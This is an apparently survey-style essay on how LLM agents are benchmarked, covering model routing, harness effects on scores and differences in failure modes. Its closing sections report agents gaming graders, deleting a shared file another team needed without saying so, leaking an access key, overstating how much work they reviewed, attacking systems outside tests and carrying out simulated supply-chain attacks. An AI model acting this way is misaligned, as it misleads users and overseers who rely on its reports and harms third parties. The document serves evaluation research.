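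The original pair scored 0.907 on average, at $1.18 for all 100 tasks. Kimi K2.7, the best open model, scored 0.868 at $2.78. Qwen 3.6 27B, the best small one, scored 0.809 at $5.65. An agent re-reads nearly the same context at every step, and OpenAI discounted repeated text while Qwen's provider did not. Salikhov had built the agent to compensate for the weaknesses of OpenAI's models, which probably explains part of the gap in scores but not the difference in price.

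### How small error rates add up

Getting most steps right does not mean passing most tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, set out the arithmetic. If each step succeeds with probability p, and one error ruins the task, then:

chance of completing t steps = p^t

number of steps at which that chance falls to s = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | Steps until success falls to 50% |
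|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 13% | 35 |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 693 |

To be "enough" for a long task, a small model has to be almost as reliable on each step as the large model it replaces. Suppose a large model gets 99.5% of steps right, so it completes 78% of 50-step tasks. If a developer moves the 35 easiest steps to a small model that gets 99% of them right, the completion rate falls by 13 points, to about 65% (0.99^35 × 0.995^15). That half-point difference per step is too small to detect with AgentFloor's 10-point margin.

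The formula assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every step and impossible to undo. None of these assumptions holds for real agents. For example, an agent can fix a mistake after a test fails, so it may complete long tasks more often than the formula predicts.

Models can also do worse as a task gets longer. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to look up one word per turn and keep a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even for the best model in the main comparison, Qwen3 32B, accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns. Smaller models failed sooner. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the history, the models made more mistakes, except for those that reason before answering.

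Failures in longer tasks often come in bursts. In a simulated vending-machine business described in the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026), capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly off course and rarely recovered. The survey concludes that the formula is a useful baseline but not an established law.

Small models fall behind on longer tasks. Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, timed experts on 753 search and coding tasks, then gave the tasks to four Qwen3 models. On tasks that took a person up to six seconds, the 4B model passed about 90% as many tasks as the 32B model. On those that took between 12.5 minutes and an hour, it passed about 21% as many. The 32B model was the largest in the study, so the results do not show how small models would compare with a frontier model.

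### How many steps are easy

The claim that most steps are easy is one that researchers can check by swapping models in the middle of a task. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TwinRouterBench*, did this for 970 model calls:

1. Take a run in which a strong model passed the task.
2. Replace the model at one step with a cheaper one and let the run continue.
3. Keep the cheapest replacement that still passes without adding steps.
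4. Move on to the next step, leaving the earlier replacements in place.

They sorted 11 models into four groups by price and capability. The cheapest group was enough for 689 of the 970 calls (71%), which is close to the estimates of Belcak and colleagues. But about 60% of the calls came from question answering, meeting summaries and function calling, where most tasks need only one call. On SWE-bench, where agents repair real bugs in open-source software, the cheapest group was enough for only 94 of 336 calls (28%), and half the calls needed the top group, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

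| Type of step | Calls | Cheapest group was enough | Needed one of the top two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a tool or function | 254 | 95% | 1% |
| Summarising or answering | 359 | 92% | 2% |
| Writing a code change | 88 | 44% | 50% |
| Searching for files or symbols | 85 | 39% | 49% |
| Reading a source | 55 | 31% | 56% |
| Testing and debugging | 129 | 21% | 72% |

About half of the searching and reading steps needed a stronger model, although such steps sound routine. Most of them came from code repair, where a model that reads a file also has to work out what matters for the bug. A developer choosing a model therefore needs to consider the kind of task as well as the type of step.

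Even these shares may be too favourable to cheap models, because Yang and colleagues used only tasks that a strong model had already solved, and they counted a group as good enough if any one of its models passed.

The cheapest group included both the small Qwen3.5 9B and DeepSeek V3.2, which has hundreds of billions of parameters. The search selected DeepSeek for over 90% of the question-answering and meeting-summary tasks. The study is therefore better evidence for cheap open-weight models than for models that run on a laptop.

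### Splitting one task between two models

Sending each step to a suitable model requires a router, which is software that chooses the model. *RSI-Router* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents one that chooses between Qwen3.5 9B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which came eighth on ShellBench. The router sorts steps into types, such as finding the relevant code or checking a fix, and learns from earlier runs which model should handle each type. It also gives the chosen model written advice for that type of step.

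| Tasks | Small model only | Large model only | Random choice at each step | Router | Saving against large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 65.6% | 90.6% | 84.4% | 98.4% | 75% |
| ScienceWorld (science experiments) | 14.6% | 34.4% | 20.8% | 35.9% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (code repair) | 62.5% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 84.4% | 8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 5.3% | 40.0% | 28.0% | 46.7% | 18% |

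The results with randomly chosen steps are the clearest support for the view. On Terminal-Bench, the small model passed only 5.3% of runs by itself. When it took about half the steps, chosen at random, the pair passed 28%, more than halfway to the large model's score. The small model can evidently do many of the steps in tasks it would fail alone.

The router's lead over the large model is less convincing. The Terminal-Bench test had 25 tasks with three runs each, so the gap between 40.0% and 46.7% is five runs out of 75. Li and colleagues also evaluated several versions of the router on the test tasks and reported the cheapest one that at least matched the large model, which favours versions that scored well by chance. The written advice also accounts for some of the gain. Removing it lowered the router's ALFWorld score by 12.4 points, more than its lead there, and the large model working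 alone had no such advice.

The savings were large in the household and science simulations and much smaller in code repair and command-line work, where developers often use agents. On SWE-bench, choosing a model at random cost more than using the large model throughout.

Yang and colleagues found larger savings on code repair. A router trained on their labelled steps solved 75 of 100 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 74 for Claude Opus 4.6 alone, and cut the cost from $54.73 to $25.66. The 100 tasks came from two software projects and were not a random sample. A router with hand-written rules did worse than Opus alone, solving 73 tasks at a cost of $172.56.

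The difficulty is knowing in advance which steps are hard, and models are bad at judging this. When Li and colleagues let Qwen3.5 9B decide whether the next step needed the larger model, it did worse than random choice on all five benchmarks. Yang and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to pick a group of models for each step. It chose the top group for only 7 of the 147 SWE-bench steps that needed it, and it assigned too weak a model to at least one step in each of the 40 tasks.

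One alternative is to start with a cheaper model and switch if it seems likely to fail. *SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) gave a cheaper model three turns on each SWE-bench task, then used a trained predictor to decide whether it was likely to succeed. If not, a stronger model started again from the beginning, because continuing from the cheaper model's reasoning could carry over its mistakes. This gave a better trade-off between cost and tasks solved than routers that used only the task description, since a short bug report can describe either a typo or a fault that runs through several files. At some settings, the pair solved more tasks than the stronger model alone, because each model could solve some that the other could not.

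Alazraki and colleagues ask each model for a short plan, then assign the whole task to the model whose plan offers the best balance of expected quality and cost. This cut the use of their 32B model by 52% and total costs by 35%, with a slightly higher pass rate than the 32B model alone. The method doesn't need to label individual steps as easy or hard, but it can't save money by giving the easy steps of a hard task to a smaller model.

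## The view that the harness matters as much as the model

Li and colleagues' router did worse on household tasks without its written advice, which is part of the harness, even though the models stayed the same. Supporters of this view think such effects are common, and that many gaps people credit to models come partly from the software around them.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) claim in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that when frontier models of similar strength attempt long tasks, changing the harness often affects the score at least as much as changing the model. Published scores usually come from different harnesses, and few testers describe theirs in full, so Zhang and colleagues consider most rankings of models on such tasks incomplete and possibly misleading.

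The claim doesn't cover short tasks, or comparisons in which one model is far stronger than the others. The second limit is needed because the best and worst models in ShellBench were 44 points apart, while no model's score varied by more than 18 points between harnesses. But the top three models were almost level, and GPT-6 Astra's score varied by 10 points between harnesses.

Zhang and colleagues also say they would be proved wrong if tests of several comparable models in several harnesses on long tasks showed that scores varied more between models than between harnesses.

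### How a harness changes a score

A model remembers nothing from one call to the next except what the harness puts in its context. During a long run, the history can outgrow the context, and the harness has to delete some of it, summarise it or search it for the relevant parts. If the harness drops the file that contained the bug, the model has to find it again or guess.

The harness also controls how errors get back to the model. Suppose a test command fails because of a network timeout. One harness returns a page of raw error text, which the model may mistake for a fault in its code. Another retries the command and reports a clear failure only if the retries also fail. Zhang and colleagues call the number of steps between detecting a problem and getting a correction to the model the "control lag". During those steps, the model keeps working from wrong information.

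Finally, the harness determines when the work is checked. It can accept a code change as soon as the model submits it, or first require the model to confirm that the edit took effect and the tests ran.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, shows how much the harness can matter. Its score compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number people needed, so it is not a pass rate. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results to two features of the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with summaries (compaction). The score on the public games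 rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

OpenAI has an interest in settings that raise its own scores, but ARC Prize, which runs the test, found a similar effect. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives ARC Prize's results on a separate, semi-private set of games. In the standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The adapted harness kept the model's hidden reasoning and used compaction.

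| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Changing the effort setting moved the score by up to 45 points in the standard harness and by about 3 in the adapted one. The adapted harness also cost less at every level. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard harness and 100% in the adapted one, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

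The two scores measure different things, and ARC Prize now publishes both. It uses the standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and the adapted one to find out what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it.

### Three models in three harnesses

Zhang and colleagues tested their claim with GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1. The models attempted 100 of the 500 code-repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 50 steps per task. Each model ran all 100 tasks twice in each of three harnesses.

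| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | Everything, in order | Summaries of older steps, plus a search for relevant ones | Same as improved |
| Tools | All, with long descriptions | Only relevant ones, with short descriptions | Same as improved |
| Tool errors | Raw text, no retry | Structured message, up to three attempts | Same, plus a return to an earlier state when something goes wrong |
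| Checks | None | Format of the output only | Self-check at every step, detection of loops and contradictions, full check of the output |

The results, in percentages of runs that passed, were:

| Harness | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | GLM-5.1 | Variance between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 55.0 | 52.0 | 52.5 | 1.72 |
| Improved | 58.5 | 59.0 | 56.5 | 1.17 |
| Full | 63.5 | 60.5 | 65.5 | 4.22 |
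| Variance between harnesses | 12.17 | 13.72 | 29.56 | |

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. For GLM-5.1:

mean = (52.5 + 56.5 + 65.5) / 3 = 58.17

squared distances = 32.11, 2.78 and 53.78

variance = (32.11 + 2.78 + 53.78) / 3 = 29.56

The three variances between harnesses average 18.48, which is 7.8 times the average of the three between models (2.37). The ratio was 8.7 in the first run and 6.8 in the second, so it is large even without averaging the two runs.

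The variance in scores between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models, but this ratio makes the difference sound larger than it looks in the scores, because variance squares every difference. The square root of 7.8 is about 2.8, so scores typically spread about 2.8 times as far between harnesses as between models. Moving from the minimal to the full harness added 8.5 to 13.0 points, while the best and worst models in any one harness were 2.5 to 5.0 points apart.

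The harness also changed which model came first. GPT-5.4 led in the minimal harness, Kimi K2.6 in the improved one and GLM-5.1 in the full one. Zhang and colleagues compared the order of each pair of models between each pair of harnesses, and it reversed in six of the nine comparisons.

Three of the six reversals involve a gap of half a point, which is one attempt out of 200. In the first run, there was no gap in those three cases. The reversal between GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4 is better supported. In both runs, GLM was two points behind in the improved harness and two points ahead in the full one, although two points is only two tasks per run.

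The logs suggest why the scores rose. In the minimal harness, models often found a plausible fix but then ran out of steps, lost track of what they had learned, or broke something that had worked before. With the improved harness, they made smaller, more focused code changes. The full harness caught failed edits and test commands that had not tested anything. Since running out of steps was one of the main problems, a higher step limit might have narrowed the gap between the minimal harness and the others.

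Better harnesses sometimes cost less to run. GPT-5.4's cost fell from $34 in the minimal harness to $23 in the full one because it used about half as many tokens, but costs rose for Kimi and GLM.

### Gaps on public leaderboards

Much of the other evidence comes from Kapoor and colleagues' Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers nine models and nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. Their system starts each agent in its own environment, records every model call and its cost, and sends the answer to the benchmark's grader. It accepts any harness with a simple standard interface, so testers can change the harness without rebuilding the test.

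On 50 SWE-bench tasks, they compared SWE-Agent, a harness built for code repair, with a general-purpose harness of their own.

| Model | SWE-Agent | General harness |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, low effort | 54% | 6% |
| o3 | 46% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% | 42% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0% | 6% |

GPT-5 was 8 points behind Claude Opus 4.1 in SWE-Agent and 30 points behind in the general harness. A buyer who saw only the general harness result would greatly underestimate GPT-5.

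The leaderboard's figures do not support Zhang and colleagues' claim that gaps like these are much larger than the differences between models in either harness. Models solved from 0% to 54% of tasks in SWE-Agent and from 0% to 46% in the general harness, so the differences between models were about as large as the biggest gap between harnesses. Some of the lowest scores may also reflect faulty connections between model and harness. For example, o3 solves 46% of tasks in one harness and none in another, probably because it has trouble working with the second harness at all.

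Online Mind2Web, in which agents carry out 300 tasks on live websites, offers a fairer comparison because both of its harnesses, SeeAct and Browser-Use, were built for the web. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 by 42.3% to 36.7% in SeeAct but lost by 32.0% to 40.0% in Browser-Use. Among all the models that ran in both harnesses, each model's score differed by 2 to 13 points between the two. These differences are large enough to reorder models with similar scores, but smaller than the gap between the best and worst models in either harness. Kapoor and colleagues could afford only one run of most configurations, so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain.

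A specialised harness is not always the best one. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, the benchmark's own harness beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons. Later, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reported that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better in a setup using Claude Code than in the benchmark's harness, though part of the gain came from correcting grading errors.

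A harness can raise a score without making the agent better. Kapoor and colleagues found that a tau-bench harness from the benchmark's official repository included real test tasks among its worked examples. They discarded the results of their runs with it, which had cost about $1,000.

Zhang and colleagues' clearest public example is SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of code-repair tasks from the company Scale AI. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in Scale's standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, a difference of 9.5 points. The six leading models in the standard harness were 4.9 points apart, about half as much.

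Another result from the same benchmark supports their argument less convincingly. Adding a search tool called WarpGrep raised scores by 2.1 to 2.2 points and, they say, put MiniMax 2.5 ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. But if both models gained that much, the gap between them changed by at most 0.1 points. Either the models were nearly tied before, or only one of them had the tool in the comparison.

The gap between standard and vendor-reported scores has since grown to 28 points. Morph (2026), a software vendor that tracks the benchmark, lists Muse Spark 1.1's 61.5% as the best score in Scale's harness in November 2026, and Claude Opus 5.5's 89.9% as the best in a collection of vendors' figures. Because the two scores come from different models, the gap reflects a change of model as well as a change of test setup.

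Other examples in Zhang and colleagues' collection come from teams trying to improve a harness. One automated method raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%. The company Vercel cut an agent's tools from 15 to 2, and its success rate rose from 80% to 100%. These cases show that a harness can matter a lot, but not how much it usually matters, since people rarely publish changes that made no difference.

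### How far the grid supports the claim

Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose three models of similar strength, which scored 45.4, 45.3 and 44.6 on a public coding leaderboard in April 2026. Differences between the models were therefore likely to be small, so the ratio of 7.8 is a poor guide to how much the choice of model matters in general. But choosing similar models did not guarantee large differences between harnesses, and buyers often have to choose between models about this close in strength.

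Their definition of "comparable" is also a little circular, because they judged the models' strength from a leaderboard whose scores depend on harnesses too. They admit this and say the field needs a better test.

The minimal harness inflates the ratio's numerator. Its designers deliberately left out retries, summaries and checks, which few developers would leave out of a product. Without this harness, the ratio falls to about 3.3. Kimi K2.6 gained only 1.5 points between the two remaining harnesses, less than the 5 points separating the best and worst models in the full harness.

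Zhang and colleagues accept that the 7.8 figure depends on which harnesses a tester picks, and that there is no agreed way to measure how different two harnesses are. The experiment also covers only code repair, and 91 of its 100 tasks would take a person less than an hour. It shows that the harness can matter more than the model among close competitors, but not that it usually does.

Zhang and colleagues disagree with people who expect the problem to fade as models learn to manage their own context and recover from errors. They argue that harnesses have become more complex as models have improved, and that no model upgrade can make up for missing feedback. The ARC-AGI-3 results only partly support this. GPT-6 Astra still gained 37 points from a better harness, but it scored 62.7% in the standard one, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% (although ARC Prize may have changed that harness in the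 meantime). The standard harness discarded Astra's reasoning, and Astra partly made up for this by writing itself dense notes, in its own shorthand, on where objects were and which moves came next.

Another objection is that separating the model from the harness is artificial because nobody uses a model without one. Zhang and colleagues accept this for deployment, where a company choosing a coding agent should test the whole product. But a leaderboard that ranks models has to separate the model from the harness, because its readers may use those models in other harnesses.

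### A locked harness or a full grid

Zhang and colleagues accept two kinds of test as valid comparisons of models. One locks the harness, so that every model runs in the same one. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, does this with Terminus-2, a harness that gives the model a command line and no specialised tools.

Testing every model in the same harness removes harness differences from the comparison, but the resulting order holds only for that harness. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 ranked above Claude Sonnet 4 with SeeAct but below it with Browser-Use. Even a plain harness can favor some models, because it may leave out features that others rely on more.

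The other remedy is a full grid, in which every model runs in every harness. The smallest useful version has two models and two harnesses, with the same tasks, environment, grader and stopping rules. Testers should report how much scores varied between models and between harnesses, and how often changing the harness reversed the order of two models. They should also estimate how much of the variation comes from particular pairings, such as a harness that helps one model more than another.

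Grids are expensive. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web altogether because they expected the runs to cost about $20,000.

Zhang and colleagues want testers to publish a "harness card" whichever test they use. The card would describe time and step limits, tools, context, retries, logs, checks and permissions. It takes little work to produce and lets readers see when two scores came from different harnesses, but they would still need a new test to find out how the models rank in the same harness.

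## The view that models differ in kind and a single pass rate hides it

Testing every model in the same harness shows which ones pass more tasks, but not why models fail. People who hold this fourth view think the reasons differ from model to model, so two models with equal pass rates may need different fixes, and one may do far more damage than the other when it fails.

AgentFloor provides a good example, because Gemma 4 26B and GPT-5 both passed about 60% of its runs. Karmakar and Chatterjee also classified every failed run. They went through a list of causes in a fixed order and gave each run the first one that fitted. On the long planning tasks, the two models had little in common:

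| How the run ended | GPT-5 | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 10% | 0% |
| Stopped early, after at least two successful tool calls | 39% | 23% |
| Planned, but made at most one tool call | 24% | 0% |
| Completed only part of the task | 18% | 0% |
| Ran out of steps | 8% | 41% |
| Called a tool that does not exist | 0% | 36% |

GPT-5 mostly stopped too soon and ran out of steps in only four runs, all on the same task. Gemma mostly kept going until it hit the step limit or called an invented tool. The check for invented tools came first, so some runs in the invented-tool row may have run out of steps too.

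### Fixes that work for one model

These differences matter because they call for different remedies. Karmakar and Chatterjee tried four.

The first was an extra line in the prompt telling the agent that it must call the tool for submitting its decision. On the procurement-bundle task, Ministral 3 8B went from passing none of five runs to all five. Without the line, it had made the right tool calls but then written its decision as ordinary text instead of submitting it. The line had no effect on Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3 32B, GPT-5 or GPT-5 mini, which all failed before they had a decision to submit.

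Five runs of one task is a small sample, especially because the models ran at temperature 0, which makes repeated runs nearly identical. But the finding is also based on the logs, which record what changed.

Next, they doubled GPT-5's step limit on the two hardest levels. Its pass rate on the procurement task rose from one in nine to four in nine, and it never used the extra steps on the other nine tasks. They did not try this with Gemma, which ran out of steps much more often. They guess that Gemma would use the extra steps to invent more tools.

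The third remedy was to turn off reasoning in the Qwen3 models. On tasks that need two tools in sequence, this raised the 32B model's pass rate by 12 points and lowered the 14B model's by 12.

The last was a prompt that told the agent to plan first, then act, then submit. All four models tested with it did worse, by 5 points (Gemma) to 33 points (Ministral 3 8B), even though it seemed a natural fix for stopping early. Ministral followed the instruction not to call tools while planning, then wrote an answer without ever calling one.

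So no prompt is neutral between models. If AgentFloor's standard prompt had included the line about submitting, Ministral would probably have passed the procurement task every time, and the other four models' scores would have stayed the same.

### What the records of runs show

A trace is the full record of a run, including everything the model wrote and every tool call and result. For *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) read 900 traces by hand. They came from KAMI, a benchmark of office-style computing tasks such as creating files, analysing spreadsheets and querying databases. Roig took 30 traces from each of three models on each of ten tasks. The models were Granite 4 Small, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1, with overall accuracy on the benchmark ranging from 58.5% to 92.2%.

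Four types of failure kept coming up:

- The model acts before it looks, for example by guessing how a database is organised.
- It can't find something the task mentions, so it substitutes something plausible.
- Irrelevant data in the workspace misleads it.
- It loses its grip on a longer task and produces malformed tool calls or repeats itself.

Roig argues that a score of 75% doesn't show whether the other 25% are random slips or serious, repeated errors. That is true of any single number. But he also found that the four types of failure occur across model families, which suggests that models share weaknesses and differ in how often each occurs, a milder claim than that they differ in kind.

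Models also differ in how much they vary from run to run. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 tasks involving email, calendars, contacts and calculations, and ran each task ten times. For each pair of runs, he compared the order in which the agent called its tools:

similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one sequence into the other) / (length of the longer sequence)

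Suppose one run finds an email, looks up the sender and schedules a meeting, while another skips the look-up. The two sequences differ by one edit and the longer one has three calls, so their similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67.

The averages ranged from 0.71 for Llama 3.3 70B, the only open-weight model, to 0.92 for GPT-4.1 mini. On deliberately vague requests, Llama's figure fell to 0.54, while the closed models all stayed above 0.80. The details the models filled in, such as search terms and dates, varied more from run to run, but the six models did not differ significantly in how much these details varied.

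Runs were correct 90.2% of the time where the tool sequences were most consistent, and 61.2% where they were least consistent. Yagubyan concludes that consistency can indicate reliability when nobody has graded the runs. However, his grading method creates part of this link. It requires the agent to call every necessary tool, so a run that skips one is both inconsistent and wrong. Hard tasks could also lower both consistency and accuracy. If consistency does track success, the pass rate already captures some of this difference between models.

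Code repair has the best examples of models with similar scores but different habits. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) reports a benchmark for Rails, a popular framework for building websites. It has 21 tasks, all set in one web application. Every model attempts each task three times in the same simple harness, and hidden tests determine whether a run passes.

Each task depends on one Rails feature that the request doesn't name. A model can use the feature or write its own version, and the tests accept either. DeepSeek V4 Flash used the built-in feature in 8% of runs, and the best model used it in 35%. Pass rates differed much less in relative terms, at 65% for DeepSeek and 90% for Claude Fable 5. Whoever takes over the code has to maintain the home-made versions, and the pass rate doesn't reflect that extra work.

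A second round brought the number of models to twelve. GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 each passed 50 of 63 runs, but GLM ran the application's test suite about 20 times per run, while most models ran it three to six times. Muse Spark 1.2 was close behind at 76%, but it was the only model that leaked anything. It began many of its runs by printing the settings of the machine it was working on, which put the testers' access key into the logs.

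Kryukov and Petrov found that none of the working habits they measured predicted whether a model would solve a task. A buyer who only needs the tests to pass can therefore ignore those habits, but they matter to anyone who pays for computing time or keeps passwords on the same machine.

They also noticed that the models failed in different ways. The GPT-5.6 models usually found the right files but fixed them incorrectly, while Claude Fable 5 touched the right files in only about a quarter of its failures. They call this a hint because each model failed only a few times. The evidence is weaker still for Fable, because three of its six failures in the published scores were refusals to attempt the task.

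### Safety failures on everyday tasks

Some failures leave a user worse off than if the agent had done nothing. Koc and colleagues found that 15.7% of ShellBench runs broke at least one safety criterion, for example by putting private information in a reply.

The pass rate counts all these runs as failures but doesn't show how many there are. The last column below shows the share of each model's failures that were safety failures.

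| Model | Pass@1 | Runs with a safety failure | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 9.4% | 25% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 9.7% | 25% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 12.2% | 32% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 20.6% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1% | 24.4% | 31% |

Gemini 4 Carbon passed almost as many runs as GPT-6 Astra but had more than twice as many safety failures. The difference in safety failures is 11.1 points, with a 95% interval from 6.4 to 16.1. It falls to 6.8 points among runs in which the agent left files behind, so part of it comes from runs that delivered no files. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the most safety failures of any model, but they made up a smaller share of all its failures than they did for Gemini.

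Koc and colleagues attribute 75.5% of the variation in safety failures to the model and only 4.7% to the harness.

An agent can fail some of these safety criteria without doing anything dangerous. One, which 79.5% of runs failed, requires a plan to keep a child's school pickup covered, so an answer that never mentions the pickup fails. Koc and colleagues interpret six of the ten most-failed safety criteria in the public part of the benchmark the same way. Other failures are more serious. On a task about freight bills, 40.3% of runs recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment.

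An agent can also meet every correctness criterion and still break a safety criterion. This happened in 2,589 runs, about a tenth of those with fully correct work.

### Cheating to finish a task

A pass rate can conceal cheating and also be distorted by it, because a run that fools the grader counts as a pass. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect.

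In one case, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. A grader that checked only the free space would have passed the run.

The rates below are averages over the 25 scenarios. Some come directly from Gray Swan and others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the launch.

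| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Pass rates rarely differ this much between models from leading companies. A buyer comparing two models with similar pass rates could be choosing between one that almost never cheats and one that cheats in most of these scenarios. Gray Swan designed the scenarios to reveal cheating, though, so models may cheat much less in everyday use.

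Testers can keep cheating out of their pass rates, but it takes work. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, an agent has to find a hidden sequence of characters by breaking into a simulated system, and the sequence looks the same if the agent found it online instead. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes how staff read the transcripts before publishing any scores. Asking models about cheating is no substitute for this review, because when AISI questioned them about their attempts, they did not reliably admit to them and described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

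### Claiming work the agent didn't do

A user who can't check an agent's work depends on its report. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether such reports are true. They asked twelve models to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs, and used the tool calls to check which files each agent had opened. They counted a file as opened if even one line unique to it reached the model.

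Every model did five reviews 20 times each, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did only two of the five. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. The last three columns group those incomplete runs by what the agent told the user.

| Model | Opened every file | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
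| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 33% | 8% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 43% | 18% | 9% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 17% | 19% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33% | 15% | 22% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 10% | 56% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
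| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 4% | 40% | 56% |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol opened every file in a similar share of runs. When they left files unopened, Opus disclosed it in 25 of 61 runs and Sol in 3 of 59. Counting only completed reviews would make the two models look equal, although a user can trust Opus's reports considerably more than Sol's.

Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files. Agents that opened every file missed 32% of the defects, while agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58%. Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed 77%, but their users at least knew it was incomplete.

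Some of the differences in the table may come from the harness. The Claude models and all four open-weight models ran in Claude Code, and each did not mention the gap in at most 22% of its incomplete runs. The other five models ran in their own vendors' harnesses, and each did not mention it in at least 30%. Claude Code may lead agents to describe what they covered, truthfully or not. The model matters too, since the share of agents that disclosed the gap still ranged from 15% to 41% within Claude Code.

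### Whether conduct follows capability

Some evidence fits the idea that stronger models also behave better, which would make a general score a rough guide to conduct. The three models with the highest pass rates on ShellBench also had the fewest safety failures. On Gray Swan's test, according to InternetUA, OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places, while open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot AI were among the worst.

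The ShellBench pattern is partly a product of the criteria, several of which fail any answer that leaves something out. A model that does more complete work will therefore also look safer. Even so, Gemini 4 Carbon is a clear exception near the top, and GPT-6 Luna, which had the lowest pass rate, did not have the most safety failures.

Cheating follows capability even less closely. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated equally often on Gray Swan's test, although Fable's pass rate on ShellBench was 15 points higher. The two models that cheated most on Gray Swan's test were closed models from large companies. AISI found that every model it checked tried to cheat in some of its cybersecurity tests, and it saw no clear trend as capability increased. The methods also varied widely. Some models searched the internet for solutions, while others attacked systems outside the test or probed the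 scoring software. AISI infers that cheating depends heavily on the details of a model's training. Its figures come from an automated monitor that misses some cases, so the true rates are probably higher.

A stronger model can also behave worse than its predecessors. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

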